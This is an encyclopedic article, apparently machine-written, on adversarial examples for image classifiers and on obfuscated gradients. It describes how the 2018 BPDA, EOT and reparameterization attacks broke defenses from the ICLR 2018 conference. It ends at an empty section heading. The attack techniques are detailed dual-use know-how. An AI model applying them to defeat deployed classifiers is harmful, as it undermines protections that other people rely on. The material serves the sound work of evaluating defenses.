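# Obfuscated gradients and the large-perturbation test for adversarial defenses

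## Adversarial examples, gradient-based attacks and obfuscated gradients

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave the photograph a different label. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) show two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies the second as a yield sign.

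Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for adversarial defenses, estimated the literature at more than 3,000 papers and warned that it is often unclear which defenses improve robustness and which only make the usual attacks overestimate it. A good defense removes adversarial examples or pushes them further from ordinary inputs, but a defense can also score well without doing either if it makes unreliable the gradient that most attacks follow to find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this fault obfuscated gradients and found it in seven of nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference.

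### Threat models, norms and budgets

Goodfellow (2018) points out that the term "adversarial example" has no standard definition, and prefers one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. That definition is too broad to measure a defense against, so work on image classifiers adds a limit. Athalye and colleagues call an image x′ an adversarial example for the image x if x′ is close to x under a stated distance measure and the classifier's label for x′ differs from the true label. This assumes that a small enough change never alters what the image shows, so the correct label stays the same.

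The limit is part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a robustness claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a claim to resist untargeted attacks is stronger.

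In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and the defense, including the architecture and weights. If the defense is randomized, the attacker knows the distribution of its random choices but not the particular draw. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or works from another model. Papernot and colleagues queried a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only labels to them, and trained a substitute network on those labels. The hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built against the substitute. Adversarial examples often transfer in this way from one model to another.

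Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of security engineering that designers should assume the attacker knows how the mechanism works. A model that resists every white-box attacker also resists every black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

Distance needs a formula. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and write δ = x′ − x for the change, a list of numbers with one entry for each pixel and color channel. Two norms dominate the literature:

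‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value but lets the attacker change every value at once. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall ℓ2 length of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many. The cap is called the perturbation budget, ε. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, RobustBench sets ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) under ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 under ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.009.

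Differences in notation can make perturbation budgets hard to compare across papers. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write the same ℓ∞ budget as 8, because they count pixel values from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 figures are even harder to compare. Athalye and colleagues normalize theirs by the number of pixels, so their 0.005 and RobustBench's 0.5 are on different scales.

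Neither norm matches human sight very well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a picture shifted by one pixel looks unchanged but is usually far from the original in ℓ2 distance. Carlini and colleagues accept that these limits are artificial but keep them because a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a realistic one.

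### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

The gradient of the loss is a far better guide for changing an image than random search, because an image has thousands of values and the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. During training, a program computes a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when a model with weights θ gives a poor answer for the input x with label y, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises.

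Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

FGSM moves every input value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The three researchers use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. With ε fixed, this change grows with n, so in a large image many tiny changes to the pixels add up to a big change in the score. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

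FGSM applies the gradient at a single point to the whole distance ε, and the loss of a deep network curves along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Π denotes projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest allowed point. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and then to the range from 0 to 1. The attack increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to minimizing the negative loss. Attackers commonly run the attack several times, each from a random point inside the budget.

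In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They tested ordinary networks and networks they had trained to be robust, so their evidence does not cover defenses that interfere with the gradient.

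The same paper gives the standard form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated as training goes on. It is a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, each training step runs a few PGD steps on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images. Mucsányi and colleagues count T + 1 forward and backward passes per batch for T attack steps, compared with one in ordinary training. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%.

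### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change the budget allows. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the inputs on which the attack fails.

Suppose that a classifier gets 530 of 1,000 images wrong under attack. Anyone can confirm these errors by feeding the altered images to the model. For each of the other 470, either no adversarial example lies within the perturbation budget or the attack failed to find one. The true robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is therefore at most 47%, and it could be zero.

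Uesato and colleagues put this into symbols. Let L(θ) be the true adversarial risk, the average over test inputs of the worst loss within the budget, and let L̂(θ, f) be the average loss that one particular attack f achieves. No attack can exceed the worst case, so L̂ is never larger than L. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Ordinary testing has no such bias, because the average loss on fresh test data may come out too high or too low, and the errors cancel over many samples. The loss measured under attack errs only in the defense's favor, and the gap can be very large. One defense in the study, which cleans up each image before classifying it, had 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in its original evaluation. A stronger attack, with changes of at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

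A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists. Croce and colleagues leave such certified figures off their leaderboard because they often understate robustness by a wide margin. The alternative is to estimate robustness with an attack, which can miss adversarial examples because it takes too few steps, uses a badly chosen step size, or is hindered by the model itself.

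### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Papernot and colleagues used the term gradient masking for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The label is constant within regions and changes abruptly at their borders, so the gradient provides no direction to follow. An attacker can still train a smooth model to imitate the classifier, craft adversarial examples against that model, and use them on the classifier.

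They showed the same weakness in defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients around training points. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network, but it succeeded at every distillation setting they tried when they ran it on an undistilled substitute and transferred the resulting adversarial examples.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, distinguishes robust models from masked ones geometrically. A robust model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, lies further from the input, whereas a masked model's boundary can stay where it was while the gradient points in a different direction.

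*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training can produce gradient masking even when the designer doesn't intend it. The paper examined networks trained on single-step attacks such as FGSM, which take little enough compute to use on large datasets. A network can reach a low loss in this training either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface that curves so sharply near the data that a single gradient step fails to find an effective adversarial example.

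The researchers found the second in an Inception v3 network, an ImageNet classifier. They compared the directions of single-step and multi-step attacks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.13 for a standard network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average size had risen from 0.10 to 0.17, so it had not faded, but it was pointing the wrong way. Single-step perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network itself caused errors on 26.6% of images, while those computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%.

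Gomes reports a more extreme case on CIFAR-10. A network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 16/255 had 71% accuracy on unaltered images and 77% under FGSM at ε = 8/255, so the attack made the images easier to classify. Under PGD with the same budget, accuracy was 0%. Masking also occurs outside neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with a gradient-free attack on several kernel-based classifiers and inferred from the results that masking was present in one of them, a Laplace-kernel model.

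Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking that results from how a defense is built. This excludes Tramèr's networks, whose misleading gradients arose during training. There are three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect. They arise when a defense contains an operation without a usable derivative, or when its arithmetic is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000 at ten levels. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves every digit unchanged.

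Stochastic gradients arise when a defense uses randomness at test time. One of the ICLR defenses resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and then pads it at random to 331. A gradient computed through one random draw is correct for that draw, but the next run uses a different draw. The attacker needs the gradient of the average behavior across draws, which a single draw estimates badly.

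Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defenses that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move a suspicious image toward a more probable one before classification. Backpropagation through such a loop multiplies the gradient by one factor per pass. Over 100 passes, factors of 0.9 shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size and factors of 1.1 grow it about 13,800 times, and either change leaves it of little use to an optimizer.

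### A classifier that rounds its input

Shattering is easiest to see in one dimension. Let the input be a single gray value x between 0 and 1, which a classifier has to label "dark" or "bright". The classifier's probability for "bright" is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.49)))

so the decision boundary lies at 0.49. Take the input x = 0.47, whose true label is "dark", and a budget of ε = 8/255. The loss is −ln(1 − p(x)), and its slope is 20 · p(x), about 8.0 at this input. The slope is positive, so FGSM moves x up by ε, to 0.501. There p is 0.56 and the classifier answers "bright". The attack has worked.

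Now add a defense that rounds the input to the nearest of eight levels, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, before classification:

q(x) = round(7x) / 7

The input 0.47 becomes 3/7, about 0.429. The probability of "bright" drops from 0.40 to 0.23, so the classifier is right and more confident than before. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is now 20 · p(q(x)) · q′(x). But q is a step function, flat except at seven jumps where it has no derivative, so q′(x) and the slope of the loss are zero almost everywhere. FGSM adds ε · sign(0), which is zero. PGD, if it starts at x, stays there no matter how many steps it takes, so an evaluator would record this input as robust.

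| | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss at x = 0.47 | about 8.0 | 0 |
| Where FGSM ends | 0.501, "bright" (wrong) | 0.47, "dark" (right) |
| Nearest misclassified value | just above 0.49 | just above 0.50 |
| Distance from x | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An adversarial example still exists after rounding. Any value just above 0.50 rounds up to 4/7, where p is 0.84 and the classifier outputs "bright" with some confidence. Rounding has increased the input's distance to the decision boundary from 0.02 to 0.03, which is still within the attacker's budget of 0.031. Even that small gain is luck, because rounding moves the boundary to the midpoint between two levels, which brings it closer to inputs on the other side. A "bright" input at 0.53 was 0.04 from the old boundary, out of the attacker's reach, but is 0.03 from the new one, within reach.

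An attacker can easily bypass the defense by running FGSM on the classifier without rounding. The value it finds, 0.501, also fools the classifier with rounding. Random starts would help PGD only a little, because each run stays where it starts and only about one start in 46 lands in the misclassified part of the budget.

Researchers have used rounding as a defense. One of the ICLR 2018 papers tried several input transformations, including bit-depth reduction, which stores each pixel with fewer levels. RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients because gradient attacks fail on them and the alternative attacks are either weaker or hard to standardize. Croce and colleagues add that they know of no defense that relies only on zero gradients and achieves competitive robustness.

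*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily quantized networks, which use only a few distinct numerical values so that they fit on small devices. There too, an attacker can build the adversarial example on the smooth, full-precision version and use it against the quantized one. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds a parallel among defenses against attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Those defenses changed the gradients, but evaluators did not adapt their attacks, so part of the apparent privacy came from the evaluation.

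## How seven of nine defenses from ICLR 2018 were broken

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, accepted 13 papers on adversarial defenses in 2018, according to a talk by Athalye and colleagues. They attacked nine of these defenses. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Their study won a best paper award at ICML, another major machine learning conference. The accuracy it reports for each defense under attack is an upper bound as of 2018, which a later attack could lower.

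### The nine papers and the rules of the test

Athalye and colleagues chose the papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This left out two papers with provable guarantees and the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues, which claimed only black-box security. Those three and the nine chosen make 12 papers, and Athalye and colleagues don't mention the thirteenth. They included a detector of adversarial examples that its designers had not proposed as a defense, because others might be tempted to use it as one.

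The three researchers kept to the norm and budget in each paper's threat model, since a larger budget often makes adversarial examples easy to find and breaking a defense that way would prove little. If a paper claimed robustness on MNIST and another dataset, they attacked only the version for the larger dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the whole test set and counted any wrong answer as a success. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 randomly chosen images and gave the attack a random target class for each, because ImageNet has so many similar classes that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman means little.

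The attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps. Athalye and colleagues used PGD under ℓ∞ and, under ℓ2, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the classifier gives the wrong answer. Before attacking, they reproduced each defense's reported results against the original attacks, so a fall in accuracy was unlikely to come from a faulty copy of the defense. They also showed their results to the defenses' designers and published their code.

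The original threat model is debatable for two of the papers. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, call their attacks white-box because the attacker has the classifier's weights, but that is not the same as attacking the classifier and the defense together. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested their defense in what they call a gray-box setting, where the attacker knows the network but not the defense. They also argued that their method would be hard to attack even if the attacker knew it. The new attacks refute that argument but not the gray-box measurements.

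| Defense | Dataset and budget | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | over 60% | 0% |
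| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

A dash means there is no single comparable figure. The ℓ2 budgets are normalized by the number of pixels. The reported figures for random resizing and Defense-GAN come from attacks with larger budgets than those in the table.

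### BPDA: a substitute for the missing gradient

Several of the defenses put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the output for an image x is f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of the derivative of g and the gradient of f at g(x). The gradient of f is usually usable, but the derivative of g is zero, missing or wrong, which makes the product wrong or unavailable too. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces only the derivative of g.

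The simplest case is a preprocessor that changes the image very little, so that g(x) ≈ x. Many preprocessors have this property, because the classifier still has to recognize the image afterwards. Up close, such a function may be a staircase with flat steps, but over longer distances it rises about as fast as its input, so its slope is about 1 on average. The attacker therefore uses the derivative of the identity function in its place:

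∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

One step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the current image x̂ through the real preprocessor to get g(x̂).
2. Run the classifier on g(x̂) and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier as far as its own input, and stop there.
4. Use the resulting gradient to change x̂, bring the result back within the budget, and repeat.

The rounding classifier in the previous section is an example of this with a single number as input. The input was 0.47, its true label was "dark", and the gradient was zero. Under BPDA, the forward pass still rounds 0.47 to 3/7, as the defense requires. The slope of the classifier's loss at 3/7 is about 4.5, and BPDA passes this value back as if rounding had a slope of 1. FGSM then raises the input by 8/255 to 0.501, which rounds to 4/7, and the classifier labels it "bright".

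The general form works on any network layer fⁱ that has no usable derivative, even if the layer is not a preprocessor or its output does not resemble its input. The attacker finds a differentiable function g with g(x) ≈ fⁱ(x), runs the forward pass through the real fⁱ, and replaces fⁱ with g on the backward pass. Using the identity function as g amounts to the straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2013 in work on training networks with stochastic neurons.

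Using the substitute in both passes would aim the attack at a different classifier. Suppose an attack on the rounding example looks for the smallest change that works. With rounding replaced in both passes, it stops at 0.491, just beyond the undefended boundary at 0.49. The real defense rounds 0.491 down to 3/7 and the label stays "dark", so the attack has failed, but its own calculations don't show this. With real rounding in the forward pass, the label at 0.491 is still "dark", so the attack continues past 0.50, where the label changes. Athalye and colleagues found that substituting in both passes did not work at all against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

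Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps than PGD does on an ordinary network. BPDA can also help against a differentiable defense whose true gradient points in directions that don't help the attacker.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to break the linearity that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had blamed for adversarial examples. With l levels, the code for a pixel value x is

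τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

Because the network has a separate weight for each level, its response no longer has to be linear in the pixel value.

PGD cannot run directly on a code of ones and zeros, so the designers built their own attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the discrete codes. They used seven steps of it for adversarial training. Buckman reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack, up from the previous best of 50.00%.

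The original evaluation already included evidence that the 80% accuracy measured with LS-PGA was too high. Adversarial examples built on an ordinary adversarially trained network, without using the defended network, lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker can use those same examples, so the true white-box accuracy was at most 67%, and LS-PGA was missing adversarial examples that a cruder method found.

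To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth function that resembles the encoding. They used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the entries of τ̂ are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives 1111110000, the real code. (The paper says to round down, which would turn all ten entries into zeros and must be a slip.)

Let wₖ be the derivative of the loss with respect to entry k of the code, which ordinary backpropagation through the rest of the network supplies. The true derivative with respect to the pixel is Σ wₖ · τ′(x)ₖ. This is zero almost everywhere, because each entry of τ is flat except at its threshold. The entries of τ̂ have slope 1 where x is above k/l and slope 0 where it is below. At x = 0.66 the substitute derivative is therefore

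w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅ + w₆

and its sign tells the attacker whether to raise or lower the pixel. This is a rough guide. It ignores w₇, for instance, although the seventh entry is the next one to switch on if the pixel value rises. A pixel at 0.66 can't reach either neighboring threshold within a budget of 0.031 in any case, but if pixel values are evenly spread, about six in ten lie close enough to a threshold to change their code.

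BPDA's approximate gradient was accurate enough to break thermometer encoding. LS-PGA left 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 on a network with the encoding and no adversarial training. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that ε and to 0% at the full ε, so the encoding alone gave no measurable robustness.

For the network with both encoding and adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. An adversarially trained network without the encoding keeps about 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. They attribute this to training against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack that did not prepare the network for a stronger one. The obfuscated gradient thus weakened the training examples and also hid the resulting loss of robustness from the evaluation.

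### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how probable each pixel value is, given the pixels before it in reading order. The model typically gave adversarial images a far lower probability than ordinary ones. To clean an image, PixelDefend goes through it one value at a time and replaces each with the most probable value within ε_defend of the original value.

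A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 such choices in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones. To backpropagate through the whole procedure, an attacker would have to treat it as one very deep network. According to Athalye and colleagues, the designers dismissed this attack because of the computation required and because the gradients would vanish.

BPDA avoids the problem by replacing the cleaning procedure with the identity function on the backward pass. This is a reasonable substitute because the cleaned image always lies within ε_defend of the input. The attack reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. PixelDefend's headline result was higher, with accuracy against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 improving from 32% to 70%. Song and colleagues recommended combining PixelDefend with adversarial training, but against the new attack the combination was no more robust than adversarial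 training alone.

The failure of two-way substitution against PixelDefend helps explain the original results. An attack that replaces PixelDefend with the identity on both the forward and backward passes is an attack on the bare classifier, and PixelDefend cleans the resulting images quite well. The original evaluation used much the same procedure, applying PixelDefend to attacks computed on the classifier.

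### EOT: averaging over a defense's random choices

If a defense makes random choices, an attacker needs a change that works for most of them. Let t be a random transformation, such as a resizing to a random size, drawn from a distribution T. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and other colleagues had introduced in 2017, optimizes the average output of the classifier over all draws:

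∇ₓ E₍ₜ∼T₎ [ f(t(x)) ] = E₍ₜ∼T₎ [ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The first equality moves the gradient inside the expectation. For a finite number of transformations, this is valid because the expectation is a sum weighted by probabilities that do not depend on x, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The approximation on the right replaces the full average with an average over k random draws. The attacker makes fresh draws at every step, so errors from different steps tend to cancel.

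Xie, Zhang and colleagues (*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, 2017) designed the defense that randomly resizes and pads each image, using one of 12,528 possible patterns. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it came second of 107 entries in a 2017 defense competition. They tested it against attackers who know about the randomization, as in the white-box setting of Athalye and colleagues. They considered attacking all the patterns at once "computationally impossible", so they attacked 21 fixed patterns instead, using 500 images.

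Their own results suggest that attack was weak because it had overfitted to the 21 patterns it was optimized for. On an Inception v3 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack left 0.6% accuracy on those patterns, but 62.9% when the defense drew patterns at random. The 32.8% figure, the lowest they found for this network with random patterns, came from the one-step FGSM, with changes of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

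An attacker can sample from the 12,528 patterns instead of trying them all. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, a smaller perturbation budget than the one used for the 32.8% figure. The classifier put every image in the randomly chosen target class. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs, so lucky draws cannot explain the result.

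*Stochastic activation pruning* puts the randomness inside the network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treat attack and defense as a game in which the defender does best by playing at random. In each layer, activation hⱼ gets the probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

The defense makes r draws with these probabilities, sets to zero every activation it never drew, and multiplies the others by 1 / (1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ) to keep the expected value unchanged. Small activations are therefore the most likely to be set to zero, although Athalye and colleagues describe the weighting the other way round. The method needs no retraining.

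Athalye and colleagues criticize the original evaluation for taking only a single gradient step and for relying on a gradient from one random draw. This is not quite fair to Dhillon and colleagues, who averaged gradients over several draws and also tried an iterative attack, which they found much noisier and more computationally demanding than on an ordinary network. But most of their results do come from FGSM, a single-step attack.

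The new attack averaged ten draws at every step. A second problem was that the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode. The likely source is the scaling factor, whose denominator is close to zero when pⱼ is tiny. With both problems solved, accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, it was still below 10% at the larger ε.

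These figures are for pruning alone. Dhillon and colleagues also combined it with adversarial training, and reported accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than with adversarial training alone at a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged in their talk that they had usually not tested such combinations, and said some were worse than adversarial training alone. Randomness remained popular with designers. In 2022, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues wrote in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defenses that inject noise into a network still often owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

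### Input transformations that need both techniques

Guo and colleagues tested five ways of altering an image before classification:

- cropping and rescaling, with the predictions for 30 random crops averaged
- bit-depth reduction to 3 bits, which leaves the same eight levels as the rounding example
- JPEG compression
- total variance minimization, which drops pixels at random and fills in the simplest image that fits the rest
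- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of other, unaltered images

The last two worked best against strong attacks when the designers trained the network on transformed images. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong defense of this kind should be "non-differentiable and randomized". They also saw a weakness in adversarial training, because it produces a differentiable network whose gradient existing attacks can use. In effect, they recommended obfuscated gradients before the term existed.

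Athalye and colleagues used a different method for each property. They used EOT against random cropping, and BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. They combined the two against total variance minimization and quilting, averaging BPDA gradients over random draws. At the smallest budget in the original paper, where the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was 1% of the image's, the strongest defenses had kept over 60% accuracy. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget and made the model predict the attacker's target class every time.

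The attackers attacked each transformation separately. Guo and colleagues had also combined the transformations, but the attackers argued that a combination of weak defenses is usually not much stronger than the strongest one in it. They also noted that quilting might hold up better against someone who doesn't know exactly how it works.

### Reparameterization and Defense-GAN

Some preprocessors run an optimization loop on each image, and the gradient through the loop vanishes or explodes. Reparameterization removes the loop from the calculation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and its outputs are images that the preprocessor leaves alone:

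g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

It follows that f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)). The attacker can now search over z and compute gradients through f and h, without touching g.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers z into an image of a handwritten digit. To classify an image, the defense uses many steps of gradient descent from several starting points to find the z whose output G(z) is closest to the image, then passes G(z) to the classifier. The reasoning is similar to PixelDefend's, because the generator has learned to make normal digits and its output should therefore not contain the adversarial change.

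The designers had attacked their own defense by backpropagating through the whole search. With no limit on how much the image could change, that attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest version and under 5% for the strongest. Athalye and colleagues took this as evidence of a broken gradient, since an attack without a limit should always succeed.

They set h = G and minimized

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

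The first term keeps the generated digit close to the original image x. The second is a loss that falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between them. The attack ran for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, and succeeded on every image. The average change was 0.0027 in normalized ℓ2 distance, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. The generator can evidently produce adversarial examples, so a version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest G(z) would have 0% accuracy.

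In practice, Defense-GAN's search does not always find the generator's closest match to an input. Given one of these adversarial digits, which the generator can reproduce exactly, the search often returns a slightly different digit, which the classifier labels correctly. The attack then fails because it requires the search to leave generated digits unchanged, g(h(z)) = h(z). The researchers instead used BPDA, replacing the search with the identity on the backward pass. This succeeded on only 45% of images and left 55% accuracy, which is why they count Defense-GAN as partially broken. The remaining accuracy depends on the search being inaccurate, so it is weak evidence of robustness.

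The study pairs each kind of obfuscated gradient with an attack technique, using reparameterization for vanishing and exploding gradients. In practice, whatever success the attacks had against PixelDefend and the real Defense-GAN came from BPDA. Reparameterization worked only against an idealized defense, though it did show that adversarial examples existed.

### A detector that the attack could ignore

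Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as a way of studying adversarial examples. It measures how the distances from an input to its neighbors grow. With rᵢ(x) as the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbor in a batch of ordinary images, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log( rᵢ(x) / rₖ(x) ) ]⁻¹

where i runs from 1 to k. If all k neighbors are about equally far away, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms close to 0, and the LID large. Ma and colleagues found larger values for adversarial images than for normal ones. They calculated the LID at each layer of a network and trained a simple classifier on the results to tell the two kinds of image apart.

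They also tried to evade the detector by adding an LID term to the loss of an ℓ2 attack, but had 0% success. Athalye and colleagues attributed this failure to the gradient, which shows how to change an image's distances to its current k nearest neighbors but not to the different neighbors it may need to escape detection.

Breaking this defense required none of the three techniques. The researchers ignored the detector and attacked the original classifier until it was highly confident in its wrong answer. At ε = 0.015, this reduced accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. (Their results summary gives 5% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.031. Accuracy can't really rise with the budget, so the two figures must come from different attacks or measure different things.) The detector had learned to recognize the output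 of particular attacks, and a high LID may not be a property of adversarial examples in general.

### Why two defenses held

The two remaining papers both used adversarial training. The new attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model to 47%, close to the 46% that the original paper reported. Athalye and colleagues believe that this method does not obfuscate gradients. Their attacks succeeded on part of the test set, as they should on a partly robust model, and the original evaluation included all the checks they recommend for spotting a masked gradient. They noted that such training is hard to do at ImageNet scale, and that training on ℓ∞ examples gives only limited protection under other norms.

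Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, is a related method that takes less compute. It first trains one model and builds adversarial examples on it with an iterative attack. It then adds these to the training data of a second model, whose own adversarial examples come from single-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that single-step training can produce gradient masking, but Na and colleagues tested their model with Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack and reported only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015. The new attacks reduced this to 15%. PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same ε, and even at twice that ε it was more robust than cascade training was at 0.015. Cascade training survived the study because Na and colleagues had measured its robustness properly and claimed little.

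## Why an attack with a large enough budget must succeed

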